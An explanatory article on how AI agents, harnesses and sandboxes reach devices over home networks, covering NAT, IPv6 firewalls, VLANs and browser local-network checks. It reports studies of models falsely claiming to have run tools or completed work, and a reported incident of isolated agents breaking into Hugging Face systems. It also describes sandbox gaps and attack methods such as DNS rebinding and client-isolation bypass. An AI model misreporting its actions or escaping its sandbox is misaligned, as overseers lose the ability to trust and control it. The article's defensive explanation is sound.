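# Why network access does not by itself give an AI control of other devices

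## What happens when an AI model uses a network?

Network access lets a program exchange data with other machines. Controlling a device is narrower and means that the device carries out the program's commands. A web browser exchanges data with hundreds of computers in an ordinary day and controls none of them. Companies now give large language models such as Claude and ChatGPT tools for searching the web, running code and calling other services, so many of these systems can send data over the internet. That alone does not let them control the phones, lamps, cameras and computers on someone's home network. Some AI systems can control such devices, depending on the machines and permissions involved.

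The AI itself is only one part of such a system. The *model* is the trained AI, which takes in text or other data and produces text. The *harness* is ordinary software that carries out the model's requests to use tools and returns the results. An *agent* is a model and its harness working through a task in many steps. Only the harness, or a program it starts, connects to a network, though people may speak loosely of what "the AI" can reach.

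For example, a user at home might ask a hosted chatbot, whose model runs on the provider's servers, to switch off the lamp at 192.168.1.40. The lamp is a Wi-Fi bulb that accepts commands over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use.

### From sentence to packet and back

The harness begins by sending the model the user's message together with a list of available tools: their names, what each one does, and what inputs each one takes. The model then produces text. If that text is a tool request, it has a fixed structure, with the name of a tool and its arguments. For the lamp, the tool might be one that runs shell commands, and the argument might be this line, which uses the common program curl to send an HTTP request:

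`curl --request PUT --data '{"on": false}' 192.168.1.40/state`

So far, nothing has been sent to the lamp. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model's output ends with a signal that it has stopped to use a tool, and the harness reads that signal and extracts the command.

Next the harness checks the request. It may compare the command with a list of rules, show the user an approval prompt, or confine the command to a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network destinations a program can access. If the command passes, the harness starts curl on some machine, as a person at a keyboard would.

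That machine's operating system then puts the order into one or more *packets*, small blocks of data each labeled with its source and destination. The label includes an *address*, the number of a machine's connection to a network, and a *port*, a number that identifies one program on that machine. A program that waits for messages at a port and answers them is a *service*. HTTP requests go to port 80 unless the command specifies another, so this request goes to port 80 at 192.168.1.40.

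How the packet travels depends on where it starts. A *local network* consists of the devices joined by one home's or organisation's own router, cables and Wi-Fi, and the router passes packets between that network and others. In a typical home, every address on the local network begins with the same three numbers. If the sending machine is 192.168.1.12, its operating system treats 192.168.1.40 as part of the same network and sends the packet straight across the Wi-Fi. If the sender is somewhere else, the packet has to go to a router first. The internet's addressing rules reserve every address that begins with 192.168 for private use, and routers on the public internet do not forward packets to them. Millions of homes reuse these addresses, so the lamp's address does not identify one particular device across the internet.

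If the packet arrives, the two machines exchange three short packets to open a connection, and then curl sends the instruction to turn off the lamp. The service on the lamp reads it, turns off the light, and replies with a status code, usually 200 for success. The harness copies that reply into the conversation as text, which is all the model receives from the lamp. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either requests another tool or writes an answer for the user. Failures come back the same way. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes how a harness can return a network error as a message flagged as an error.

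### The same command from three places

In a chatbot that people use through a browser, the harness and its commands usually run in the provider's data centre. Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, part of the developer documentation for Claude, describes a container (an isolated slice of a server) with no internet access. The containers in OpenAI's *Shell* also have no outbound network access by default. To allow some, an administrator sets a list of allowed domains for the organisation, and each request must then name the domains it needs from that list. The cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can use the network while it installs software, but the agent then works offline unless the user decides otherwise. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the user can also limit an environment to certain domains and certain HTTP methods. Allowing only requests that read data would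 let a web page load but block the PUT request that controls the lamp.

Consumer apps restrict network access less. According to Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, network access is on for individual plans so that Claude can install software packages from approved sources. It is off by default for new Enterprise customers, but their administrators can allow access to some or all domains outside a legal blocklist. Anthropic gives cloud sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, a default list of allowed domains. According to E2B's *Internet access*, all of the company's agent sandboxes have outbound access unless the customer turns it off.

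A data-centre container with full internet access still has no route to the lamp at 192.168.1.40 in someone's living room. From the container, that address either leads nowhere or belongs to an unrelated machine in the data centre. An outsider would have to get through the home router, which shares one public address among many private ones (network address translation, or NAT) and usually filters incoming traffic (a firewall).

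Coding agents such as Claude Code and the local version of Codex run the harness on the user's laptop. The model stays in the data centre, but its commands run on the user's machine. The model can output exactly the same line as before, but the packet now starts a few metres from the lamp. Only the harness's restrictions can stop the packet before it leaves the laptop, and Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen different ones.

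Codex runs commands without network access by default and shows an approval prompt when a command needs it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, once a user turns the network on, commands get unrestricted outbound access unless the user changes other settings, so they can reach the lamp. An optional filter, `network_proxy`, blocks private addresses, but it is off by default. With the filter on, the user has to list 192.168.1.40 exactly to let commands reach the lamp. A wildcard rule does not allow it, and a name that resolves to a private address stays blocked even if the name is on the list. A user who turns on network access must therefore also know to turn on the filter to keep the agent away from other devices in the house.

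In Claude Code, the sandbox around shell commands is off by default. Without it, a command that the permission rules or the user approve has the same network access as any other program on the laptop. With the sandbox on, according to Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, a command can reach the network only through a proxy, a go-between program on the same machine that checks each destination against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, and a new destination normally brings up a prompt. Unlike Codex's filter, this proxy has no general block on private addresses. It blocks names that resolve to the laptop itself, but it lets through an allowed name that resolves to another machine on a private network. Whether a command can connect to a bare IP address like the lamp's depends on the allowed list and the permission mode. Only TCP traffic can leave the sandbox, so a sandboxed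 command cannot reach the smart bulbs that are controlled over UDP, a lighter protocol that, unlike TCP, sends data without first opening a connection.

The sandbox has documented gaps, and Anthropic says that sandboxing "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary". Claude's web-fetching tool runs outside the sandbox, as do local servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model can request a retry without the sandbox. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the retry runs without a permission prompt. An organisation can disable these retries.

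An agent may also be able to run commands in two places, a hosted container and the user's laptop. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes confuses them, choosing the wrong tool or treating files in one as if they existed in the other. If an agent fails to reach the lamp from the container, the user could conclude that the agent can't reach it at all, even though the same command would have worked from the laptop.

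The remaining place is a hub in the home, a small, always-on computer that already operates the lamp. The user's sentence goes to the model in the data centre, the tool request comes back to the hub, and the hub sends the final packet across the local network. Whether that packet can reach the lamp depends on where the last connection begins. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* likewise distinguishes MCP connections that start in the customer's own environment from those that start from OpenAI's service and can reach only what that service can reach. If the hub's manufacturer runs a public server that passes orders down to the hub, a connection from OpenAI's service is enough to reach the hub.

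Anthropic notes in its help article on file creation that MCP connections still carry traffic when an administrator has switched off the sandbox's network. A chatbot whose code runs in a sandbox with no network access may therefore be able to switch off a lamp through an MCP connection that somebody has set up and authorised. An agent with open internet access cannot do this without such a connection.

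### The four conditions for control

Four conditions must hold at once for a command to take effect on a device. If a lamp stays on after a command to turn it off, the text returned to the harness often shows which condition failed.

1. A path. Packets from the machine that runs the command must be able to reach the device, and the replies must be able to return. Without a path the usual result is a timeout or a message such as "no route to host".
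2. A listening service. Some program on the device must be waiting at the port where the packet arrives. If the lamp is on the network but nothing listens at port 80, the result is "connection refused". If someone has cut its power at the wall switch, there is only silence.
3. Authority, or a flaw in its place. The service must accept the sender's right to give the order. The sender may hold a credential, such as a password, key or token; the service may require none; or a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system's rules forbid, may let the order through anyway. A service that turns the sender away over HTTP typically returns status 401 or 403.
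4. A suitable command. The order must belong to the device's command set, the fixed list of requests that its software understands. A bulb that can switch, dim and change colour has no request for unlocking the front door. An order outside the set usually produces status 400 or 404.

These signals are only clues. A firewall that silently drops packets produces the same timeout as an unused address, and some services return vague errors to reveal less to strangers.

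The conditions concern the sending machine, the receiving machine, and the permissions between them. They do not directly concern the model's ability, so replacing the model in a sealed container with a better one does not give the container a connection to the outside. But somebody can change any of the four. A user can add an address to a list, and a manufacturer can ship a bulb that requires no password. An attacker, human or AI, can also look for a route or a flaw that the owner missed, and a skilled attacker is much more likely to find one.

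Plain network access, the ability to send data out to the internet, meets at most part of the first condition. For the lamp, a container in a data centre does not meet even that part. An agent on the laptop may well have a path to the lamp and find a service listening, but the bulb may accept commands only from the manufacturer's app.

### Claims of action without the action

The chatbot can answer "Done, the lamp is off" whether or not any machine sent a packet, because the model produces that sentence the same way it produces any other.

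In the best-known early case, from April 2025, Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at the research lab Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 without giving it any tool for running code. As they report in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, it still claimed to have run code, sometimes on a laptop outside the chat, and often invented more details when users questioned it. Users of the released model had similar experiences. One, whose report appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, was looking for a place to get oatmeal and received an answer that cited several phone calls, all supposedly made within eight seconds.

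Sometimes the harness contributes to fabricated tool use. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined the failed runs of 13 mostly older models and found fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of them, depending on the model. Among the proprietary models, 469 failed runs contained no executed tool call, and in 462 of those the model had written its request for an action and its final answer in the same response. The harness gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before the action could start. In the lamp example, the model would write a correct curl command and report success, but no packet would be sent. The study treats its rates as properties of the models in that particular harness. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, issued real tool calls in 61% of runs there but in 93.5% through a different interface.

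The way a tool reports a failure also affects whether a model admits it. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced models to call a tool that never returned a usable value, then checked whether the answers admitted this. Their main test model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the tool's reply carried an error status, no answer under their standard prompt was dishonest. When the status was "ok" but the value was blacked out, 45.3% of answers either presented a value anyway or gave a false reason for withholding it. Requiring the model to declare first whether retrieval had succeeded cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. These tasks involved reading values, so applying the results to switching a lamp takes some guesswork. A model would probably admit a timeout, which is labelled as an error, but if a hub returns "ok" before the bulb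 has responded, the model has no sign that the command may have failed.

Newer and stronger models still have this problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, by giving them sets of files to review and comparing each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. Agents left at least one file wholly unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the report explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The share of incomplete runs with either kind of misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and before the GPT-5.6 models it had trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded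 them for admitting failure.

Reviewing a large pile of files is far more tedious than switching off a lamp, and the researchers chose demanding tasks partly because simpler ones did not reliably bring out the behaviour. The percentages should therefore not be applied to one-step device commands, where the true rate may be far lower. They do show that a confident report from a current model cannot be treated as a record of what it did.

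A false report can also have real effects, because the agent bases its next steps on it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent wrote that it could see a page of reservation details, although it had never taken the snapshot it needed to see the page. The agent then created two real calendar events from those details.

A separate check on an agent's work makes false claims of success much less common. Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the actual state of the systems they worked on. In one benchmark, the rate of false success claims was 44 to 52% in settings where only the agent had control, and 3% where an independent process could verify its actions. Asking a second language model to judge from the conversation worked poorly, because the judges took confident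 wording as evidence of completion.

For the lamp, the evidence is in the harness's log, which should show a tool call and a reply from 192.168.1.40. The log is reliable only if the agent cannot write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into an incident in which OpenAI agents, meant to run in isolation, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Better evidence would be a status reading that another program takes from the bulb, or looking at the bulb directly.

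## Can a program on the internet reach a device behind a router?

A program on the internet usually can't reach a device behind a home router by sending packets straight to it, because the router normally lets traffic in only when a device inside has started the exchange. But owners, manufacturers and the devices themselves make exceptions. The most important one is a connection that a device keeps open to its manufacturer's servers, which lets a phone on another continent switch on a lamp.

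### Private addresses

Routers on the internet choose where to send a packet by looking up its destination in a table of address ranges. Each network announces the ranges it holds, its neighbours pass the announcement on, and routers elsewhere learn in which direction those ranges lie. Nobody announces a route to 192.168.1.40. It belongs to one of three ranges for private use, which Rekhter, Moskowitz and colleagues (1996), in *Address Allocation for Private Internets*, set out as follows:

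- 10.0.0.0 to 10.255.255.255, about 16.8 million addresses
- 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255, about one million
- 192.168.0.0 to 192.168.255.255, which makes 65,536

Engineers often call these RFC 1918 addresses, after the document's number. Because many networks reuse them, Rekhter and colleagues expect internet providers to reject routing information about them, and they advise against forwarding packets with private addresses between organisations. A packet sent from a data-centre container to the lamp therefore stops at the first router that has no route for it.

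The purpose was to save addresses. IPv4, the older but still very common version of the internet protocol, has only about 4.3 billion. Airport departure displays and shop cash registers, two of the document's examples, rarely need an address that works worldwide. The document's one-sentence section on security says only that the memo does not deal with it.

### How a router shares one address

Devices with private addresses, such as a lamp that fetches updates or a laptop that loads web pages, reach the internet through network address translation (NAT). *Traditional IP Network Address Translator (Traditional NAT)* (Srisuresh and Egevang, 2001) describes the form that suits a home with a single public address, in which the router translates port numbers as well as addresses.

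Suppose the internet provider has given the router the public address 203.0.113.7. The laptop at 192.168.1.12 opens a web page on a server at 198.51.100.80. Its operating system picks a spare port for the replies, say 52814, and sends the packet to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web pages. Before passing the packet on, the router replaces the laptop's address and port with its own address and a free port, 40111, and records the change in a table. The lamp has meanwhile opened a connection of its own, to one of its manufacturer's servers, so the table has two entries:

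| Device | Private address and port | Router's public address and port | Remote address and port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 192.168.1.12, port 52814 | 203.0.113.7, port 40111 | 198.51.100.80, port 443 |
| Lamp | 192.168.1.40, port 49733 | 203.0.113.7, port 40112 | 198.51.100.20, port 8883 |

The web server replies to 203.0.113.7, port 40111. The router finds that port in its table, changes the destination back to 192.168.1.12, port 52814, and delivers the packet to the laptop. Neither the laptop nor the server has to do anything special.

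The container in the data centre now tries to turn off the lamp by sending its command to the home's only public address. The packet arrives at port 80 of 203.0.113.7, but the table has no entry for that port, and nothing in the packet indicates which device in the house it is for. Under Srisuresh and Egevang's rules, the router treats such a packet as addressed to itself. If the router offers outsiders no service at that port, it drops the packet or refuses the connection, and the lamp receives nothing.

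The container could also try port 40112, which does lead to the lamp. Whether the packet gets through depends on how strictly the router filters incoming traffic. *NAT UDP Unicast Requirements* (Audet and Jennings, 2007) describes three behaviours for UDP traffic. Some routers pass on anything that arrives at an open port, whoever sent it. Stricter ones accept packets only from an address that the device has already contacted, and the strictest also require the sender's port to match. Audet and Jennings recommend the loosest behaviour where compatibility matters most, for example with games, but they warn that an unauthorised packet can get through if the port happens to be open. The lamp would almost certainly reject the container's packet anyway, because port 49733 is one end of an existing connection to the manufacturer and no program is listening there for new connections.

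### Why engineers do not count NAT as security

The missing table entry kept the container out, not the rewriting of addresses. Van de Velde, Hain and colleagues (2007) make this distinction in *Local Network Protection for IPv6*, writing that translating addresses "does not provide security in itself". They give the example of a router with a permanent rule that forwards traffic on every incoming port to one machine. The router still translates each packet, but the machine is as exposed as it would be without NAT.

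A firewall can give the same protection without changing any addresses. A *stateful* firewall records which connections the inside devices have opened, lets in the packets that belong to them, and drops the rest. A NAT router does this as a side effect, because it cannot deliver a packet without a matching entry in its translation table. Van de Velde and colleagues accept that this side effect stops many simple attacks, but point out that attackers have long known how to get around it, for instance with malware that a user installs by mistake and that then works from inside the network.

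The distinction makes little difference for a home that uses only IPv4, but it matters a great deal under IPv6, the newer version of the protocol. About half of Google's users now connect over IPv6.

### IPv6 and the router's firewall

IPv6 has enough addresses for every device in every home to have a public one. The provider assigns the home a block of addresses, and a lamp that supports IPv6 may have one of them in addition to its private address, 192.168.1.40. Any machine on the IPv6 internet can send packets to the lamp's public address. The router has nothing to translate, so it can deliver the packets without a table entry, and it does so unless it has a firewall switched on.

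Woodyatt (2011), in *Recommended Simple Security Capabilities in Customer Premises Equipment (CPE)* (RFC 6092), sets out how such a firewall should behave. It should forward traffic into the home only if the traffic answers something a device inside has sent or fits an exception the owner has made. By default, it should wait at least six seconds and then answer any other attempt to open a TCP connection with an error indicating that the network prohibits it, which would give an agent outside a clearer signal than a timeout. A router that the customer manages should not, by default, make its settings pages available from outside.

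These are recommendations, and they include a large exception. A router must offer an easy option that forwards all incoming traffic, and the manufacturer may make that option the factory setting. The argument for this is that some applications need to contact devices in the home directly and work more reliably without filtering. However, it exposes devices that have no firewall of their own. Woodyatt also observes that most home routers never leave their factory configuration, so the manufacturer's choice of default determines whether most households have the filtering.

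The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for internet protocols, still has not decided whether IPv6 routers should block incoming connections by default. Its draft *IPv6 CE Router Requirements* (2024) describes a typical IPv4 router as blocking all incoming connections by default. For IPv6, the March 2026 version of the draft, Lencse's *IPv6 CE Router Requirements* (2026), calls for routers to support Woodyatt's recommendations but "takes no position on whether such functionality is enabled by default". A further version, *Basic Requirements for IPv6 Customer Edge Routers* by Lencse, Palet Martinez and colleagues (2026), was still a work in progress in July.

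The best evidence of what routers do in practice is *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?* (Rye, Levin and Beverly, 2025). Scanning all of IPv6 at 10,000 packets a second would take more than 10^27 years, so the researchers collected blocks of addresses known to be in use, kept those that appeared to belong to homes and small offices, and tried only the ten lowest addresses in each home-sized portion. This still took about 24 billion probes.

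Phones and computers usually give themselves a random IPv6 address, and at the same rate a scanner would need about 58 million years to search one home's network for it. The shortcut works because many devices also accept a second address from the router, and routers often assign these in order, starting from the lowest numbers. A random address also stops protecting a device once it contacts a server, because the server receives the address. An attacker could run a popular service and scan the devices that connect to it.

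Replies came from 93.8 million addresses, and Rye and colleagues classified 14.9 million of those as inside the home. That figure may overstate how many devices behind routers replied. Where they had replies from both an inside and an outside address, the two were equally far away in 65% of cases, which suggests that both belonged to the router. Only 17% of the inside addresses were exactly one step further away, where a device behind the router would be.

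The devices that the researchers could identify are stronger evidence. They found 45,129 HP printers, about eleven times the 4,130 they could find on the whole IPv4 internet through the search engine Shodan. They also reached 4,659 addresses of Dahua security cameras, 1,749 of Apple devices and 802 Nanoleaf smart lights. These counts are minimums, because the scan missed every device outside the ten lowest addresses. The scan cannot show what share of homes is open, since a missing reply could mean a firewall, an unused address or a device that had picked a different address. An earlier laboratory study cited in the paper found that most of the ten home routers it tested did not enable an IPv6 firewall by default.

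Few people seem to be watching for this traffic. Rye and colleagues received no complaints about their IPv6 scans, but when they ran the same kind of scan over IPv4, network operators complained, in some cases within four minutes.

In a home without an IPv6 firewall, an agent in a data centre may therefore have a path to the lamp that nobody deliberately opened. The agent's own network must support IPv6, and the agent must know or guess the lamp's address. A path is only the first of the four conditions for control. Strangers could open a page on the Nanoleaf lights with a link for uploading new firmware, the software that runs the light, but according to the page, someone must press a button on the light before the upload takes effect. Strangers could also read the Apple devices' software version, but those devices transfer data only to a computer on the same iCloud account.

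### Openings in the router

Owners can also open a path on purpose. *Port forwarding* is a permanent entry in the router's table. If the lamp's owner makes a rule that sends port 8080 of the public address to port 80 of 192.168.1.40, this command works from anywhere on the internet, as long as the lamp requires no password:

`curl --request PUT --data '{"on": false}' 203.0.113.7:8080/state`

The rule applies to every sender, including criminals who continually scan IPv4 addresses for devices to hijack. Rye and colleagues explain that such attacks have mostly hit routers, which have public addresses, and webcams, which people often make reachable through port forwarding so they can watch them from elsewhere.

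Such a rule can fail even when the owner has set it up correctly. Audet and Jennings describe how some providers put customers behind their own NAT and give each home router a private address. A packet from outside then stops at the provider's equipment, which has no entry for it, and never reaches the home router where the rule would apply.

Programs can make these rules too. With Universal Plug and Play (UPnP), a game console or camera can request an open port, and the router usually opens it without requiring a password or the owner's approval. Any program on the local network, including malware or an AI agent on a laptop, may therefore be able to open a port to outside traffic. Owners who have never heard of port forwarding may have several open ports. Woodyatt recommends that IPv6 firewalls give applications a similar way to request incoming traffic, though engineers had not agreed on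 a method in 2011.

A virtual private network (VPN) gives access to the home network only to people who hold the right key. The owner's laptop abroad encrypts a packet addressed to 192.168.1.40 and puts it inside another packet addressed to 203.0.113.7. A VPN program at home unwraps the original packet and sends it across the local network. Rekhter and colleagues described the basic idea in 1996 as a way for two private sites to communicate over a public network. If somebody installed such a VPN in the data-centre container, the command from the laptop would work there unchanged.

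A message to a home device could still go to the wrong machine if the data centre also uses addresses beginning with 192.168.1. Rekhter and colleagues advised organisations to choose their private address ranges at random to make such clashes rarer, but home routers tend to come with one of a few popular ranges already set.

The VPN program at home also has to be reachable from the internet, which often requires a forwarded port. Some products avoid this by having both ends connect out to a server with a public address, which then helps them connect directly or relays their traffic.

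### The connection to the manufacturer

Most buyers of a smart lamp will never configure a VPN, and manufacturers do not expect them to. The lamp makes the connection itself. Designs differ in detail, but when an owner on holiday abroad taps "on" in the manufacturer's app, the usual sequence is this:

1. Long before the tap, when the lamp joined the Wi-Fi, it opened an encrypted connection to the manufacturer's server at 198.51.100.20 and identified itself with a secret key. This created the lamp's entry in the router's table.
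2. The app sends a request to the manufacturer's servers, together with a token that it received when the owner logged in.
3. The servers check the token and look up whether the lamp belongs to that account.
4. If it does, they send the instruction down the lamp's open connection, to port 40112 of 203.0.113.7.
5. The router finds port 40112 in its table and passes the packet to 192.168.1.40.
6. The lamp switches on and reports its new state over the same connection, and the servers tell the app.

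The phone never needs the lamp's address, and the phone may itself be behind a NAT. The router treats the instruction in step 4 as more traffic on a connection that the lamp opened, so it lets the instruction through without port forwarding. A properly working IPv6 firewall also lets it through.

The lamp has to keep its entry in the table from expiring. For TCP, Woodyatt recommends that firewalls keep an idle connection for at least two hours and four minutes. For UDP, Audet and Jennings set a minimum of two minutes in most cases and recommend five or more, though they found that timeouts on actual routers varied greatly. They also require routers to restart the timer with every outgoing packet, so a device can keep its entry indefinitely by sending a small packet every minute or so.

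This arrangement moves control over who may operate the lamp from the router to the manufacturer's account system. The router cannot read the encrypted instruction or tell the owner's tap from that of a thief who has stolen the owner's password. Anyone who controls the manufacturer's servers can also send the lamp instructions. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists insecure cloud portals and apps, along with weak passwords, among the faults that can let outsiders control a device, and it advises people to turn on multi-factor authentication for the accounts that manage their devices. Some manufacturers' cloud systems have failed to keep unauthorized people from controlling devices.

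An AI system's access to an account can matter more than its network access, as with the MCP connections described earlier. A container that can connect only to the manufacturer's domain can still operate the lamp if it holds a valid token for the owner's account.

Coding agents that run on a laptop rely on the same kind of outgoing connection. The model's command reaches the laptop in the provider's reply, even though no machine in the data centre could have opened a connection to the laptop. Malware often works this way too, connecting outwards from an infected computer and then waiting for commands.

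An owner who suspects that a stranger is using the lamp might change the Wi-Fi password or delete a forwarding rule, but neither stops a stranger who holds a token for the account. The owner has to change the account's password, cancel its active logins and disconnect any linked apps. Blocking the lamp's outgoing traffic at the router would also work, but the owner's own app would then stop working from abroad.

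## What can an AI running inside the network still not reach?

An agent whose commands run on a laptop at home is already past the router's outer barrier, and on an ordinary home network it can exchange packets with most of the other devices. Its remaining limits depend mainly on whether someone has divided the network into parts and on what the laptop's software lets the agent do. Factories and power companies add stronger barriers, some of them physical.

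### A flat network

Engineers call a network *flat* if all its devices share one range of addresses with no filter between them. Most home networks are flat. Before the laptop can send the lamp a packet, its operating system broadcasts a request for the device at 192.168.1.40. The lamp replies with its *MAC address*, the identifier of its Wi-Fi chip, and the laptop puts that on the packet. A home router also contains a Wi-Fi access point and a small switch, which deliver the packet by its MAC address without passing it through the router's firewall. An agent that doesn't know the lamp's address can try all 254 usable addresses in the range within seconds.

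An AI running inside the network still cannot reach every device directly. Many computers run their own firewall, which drops unsolicited packets. A phone using mobile data is not on the home network. Some bulbs use Zigbee, a low-power radio system, and have no network address, so the AI has to go through their hub.

### Dividing the network

*Segmentation* puts a firewall between devices in the same building, usually by dividing them into virtual local area networks (VLANs). Switches and access points mark each packet with its VLAN number and deliver it only to devices in that VLAN. Traffic between VLANs has to pass through a router, which can apply rules about what to allow. Many routers forward all of this traffic until someone sets those rules, so devices in different VLANs may still be able to reach each other.

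Suppose the lamp's owner does write them. The laptop stays where it was, the lamp and a camera move to a second VLAN with its own Wi-Fi name, and a file server gets a third. The owner also turns on *client isolation* for the second Wi-Fi, a setting that stops an access point from passing traffic between its own devices. This table shows which device may open a connection to which:

| From | To laptop | To lamp | To camera | To file server |
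|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | – | Yes, port 80 | No | Yes, file sharing |
| Lamp | No | – | No | No |
| Camera | No | No | – | Yes, video uploads |
| File server | No | No | No | – |

Replies on an open connection always get through. The agent on the laptop can still switch off the lamp, at its new address, but its packets to the camera are blocked. It may still be able to watch the camera's recordings, since the laptop can open files on the server. Even if the agent also gained control of the server, it couldn't open a connection to the camera. It could only reply to the camera's uploads, and would need a flaw in the camera's software to get further that way.

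An agent can get around the rules in the table without breaking any of them. If the laptop can open the router's settings page and the agent finds the password, the agent can rewrite the rules. An agent with a token for the owner's camera account can also reach the camera through the manufacturer's servers, as with the lamp, without any traffic crossing from the laptop's VLAN to the camera's.

Owners also loosen the rules between VLANs for convenience. Phone apps often find speakers and printers by broadcasting on the local network, and those broadcasts don't normally cross from one VLAN to another. An owner whose phone can no longer find the printer may well add a rule that allows all traffic between the VLANs.

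### Guest Wi-Fi and client isolation

Most households will never set up VLANs, but many home routers offer a guest network, which has its own Wi-Fi name and should connect devices only to the internet. Some also offer client isolation. Hotels and universities use both.

Client isolation, a setting meant to stop devices on the same Wi-Fi network from communicating directly, is weaker than it looks. *AirSnitch* (Zhou, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested five home routers, two open-source router systems and four business-grade devices with client isolation switched on, and found a way around it on all eleven. No standard defines client isolation, so each manufacturer has built its own version, with different weaknesses.

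One weakness is that all devices on a Wi-Fi network normally share a key for reading broadcasts. A device can use this key to disguise a packet for one neighbour as a broadcast from the access point. This worked on every device in the study. A second weakness is that many access points block direct traffic between two devices but let the same traffic through if it goes via the router. On five of the eleven devices, this route led from the guest network into the main one. The third is that networks recognise devices by their MAC addresses, which any device can copy. An attacker who copies one can sometimes divert the victim's traffic.

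Together, these let an attacker sit between a victim and the internet. On a Netgear router, an attacker on the guest network took about two seconds to get into that position against a victim on the main network. The victim was streaming a YouTube video and noticed no significant lag. At two universities, the researchers also used the open guest Wi-Fi to intercept traffic on its way to their own test device on the protected network.

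The attacker must already be on the Wi-Fi or on a guest network that runs on the same equipment. Several of the attacks also need close control of the wireless hardware, which an agent confined to ordinary shell commands would not have, though an agent with administrator rights might. Intercepting traffic does not decrypt it, so the attacker could not read the lamp's encrypted connection to its manufacturer, but could read a plain HTTP command from the laptop to the lamp. Zhou and colleagues note that services on local networks are more likely to use unencrypted connections.

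In the table above, the two "No" entries between the lamp and the camera depend only on client isolation. The other "No" entries depend on VLANs and firewall rules, which were harder to bypass. When the researchers put the guest network of one TP-Link access point into its own VLAN, none of their techniques worked. However, few of the devices they examined seemed to support VLANs without new software.

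### Permissions on the laptop itself

The laptop's software can also stop a packet before it reaches any network. The harness's sandbox, covered earlier, can do this, and the operating system sets further limits. An agent normally runs with the rights of the user who started it. Those rights are enough to open a connection to the lamp, but usually not to change the laptop's firewall or build the unusual packets that some attacks need.

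Phones and Macs ask the user before letting an app contact other devices on the local network. iPhones have done this since iOS 14 in 2020, and Macs since macOS 15 in 2024. Google's Home app, for example, needs this permission to set up a Chromecast (Google, 2025). On Apple's systems the permission covers the whole local network, so an app allowed to look for a speaker may also contact a camera.

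Macs have an exception that is important for coding agents. Under the rules Apple introduced with macOS 15, command-line tools started from its Terminal app need no permission, and neither do the programs those tools start. An agent launched from Terminal can therefore send its curl command to the lamp without a prompt from the operating system. If the user launches the same agent inside a code editor, it can reach the lamp only if the editor has permission.

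Android was later to add a local network permission. *Intent to Ship*, the Chrome team's launch notice for its own restrictions, described the permission as still being added in September 2025 (Thompson, 2025). Android 16 had it only as a test that developers could switch on, and Google planned to enforce it for apps built for the next major version.

### How web pages attack routers

A browser usually has whatever permission it needs to use the local network, and it routinely runs programs written by strangers. Almost every web page contains JavaScript, which runs on the visitor's laptop, inside the local network.

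In *cross-site request forgery* (CSRF), a web page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site or device. Browsers normally stop the page from reading the reply, but they still send simple kinds of request, and the request alone may do the damage. According to MDN's *Local network access*, a guide for web developers, a common attack tries to change the router's DNS settings. DNS turns names such as example.com into addresses, so whoever controls those settings can send the whole household to a fake bank site. Many owners never change their router's default password, which makes the attack easier. Mozilla's *LocalNetworkAccess* adds that some devices trust any request that comes from the local network.

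The lamp in the running example is fairly safe from this, because a browser checks that a device allows PUT requests from another site's page before sending one. A lamp controlled through ordinary web links would not have this protection.

*DNS rebinding* gets around the rule against reading replies. van Ieperen (2026), in *Local Network Access Standard*, a master's thesis, sets out how it works:

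1. The victim opens a page on the attacker's domain. The attacker's DNS server gives the page's real, public address but marks the answer as valid for only a very short time.
2. The page's script waits until the answer has expired, then sends another request to the same domain.
3. This time the DNS server answers with a private address such as 192.168.1.1, which often belongs to the router.
4. The browser sends the request to the router. Because the name, protocol and port have not changed, it treats the router as part of the attacker's site and lets the script read the reply.

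Programs on the laptop are also targets. In 2017 the security researcher Tavis Ormandy found that a malicious web page could use DNS rebinding to run commands on computers running the file-sharing program Transmission. More recently, the same kind of attack worked on MCP Inspector, a tool for testing connections between language models and outside software.

### How Chrome checks local requests

Google's first attempt at a defence, Private Network Access, required a device to approve requests from public websites before Chrome would send them. This caused compatibility problems, and it could not stop software that was working with the website, because that software would approve the requests. In June 2025, researchers disclosed an example of such cooperation. Android apps from Meta and Yandex had been listening on people's phones for messages from the companies' tracking scripts, which let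 the companies connect users' web browsing to their app accounts.

The replacement, Local Network Access, asks the user. Google planned it for Chrome 141 but postponed it by one version because of a bug, and it arrived in Chrome 142 in October 2025. WICG's *Local Network Access*, a draft specification from an incubator group for web standards, defines the check. In outline, with a page that tries to contact the lamp:

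1. The browser records the address that the page came from and assigns it to one of three *address spaces*. *Loopback* addresses, such as 127.0.0.1, lead back to the same machine. *Local* addresses, such as 192.168.1.40, have a meaning only within one network. All others are *public*.
2. When the page makes a request, the browser connects to the target and sorts the target's address in the same way.
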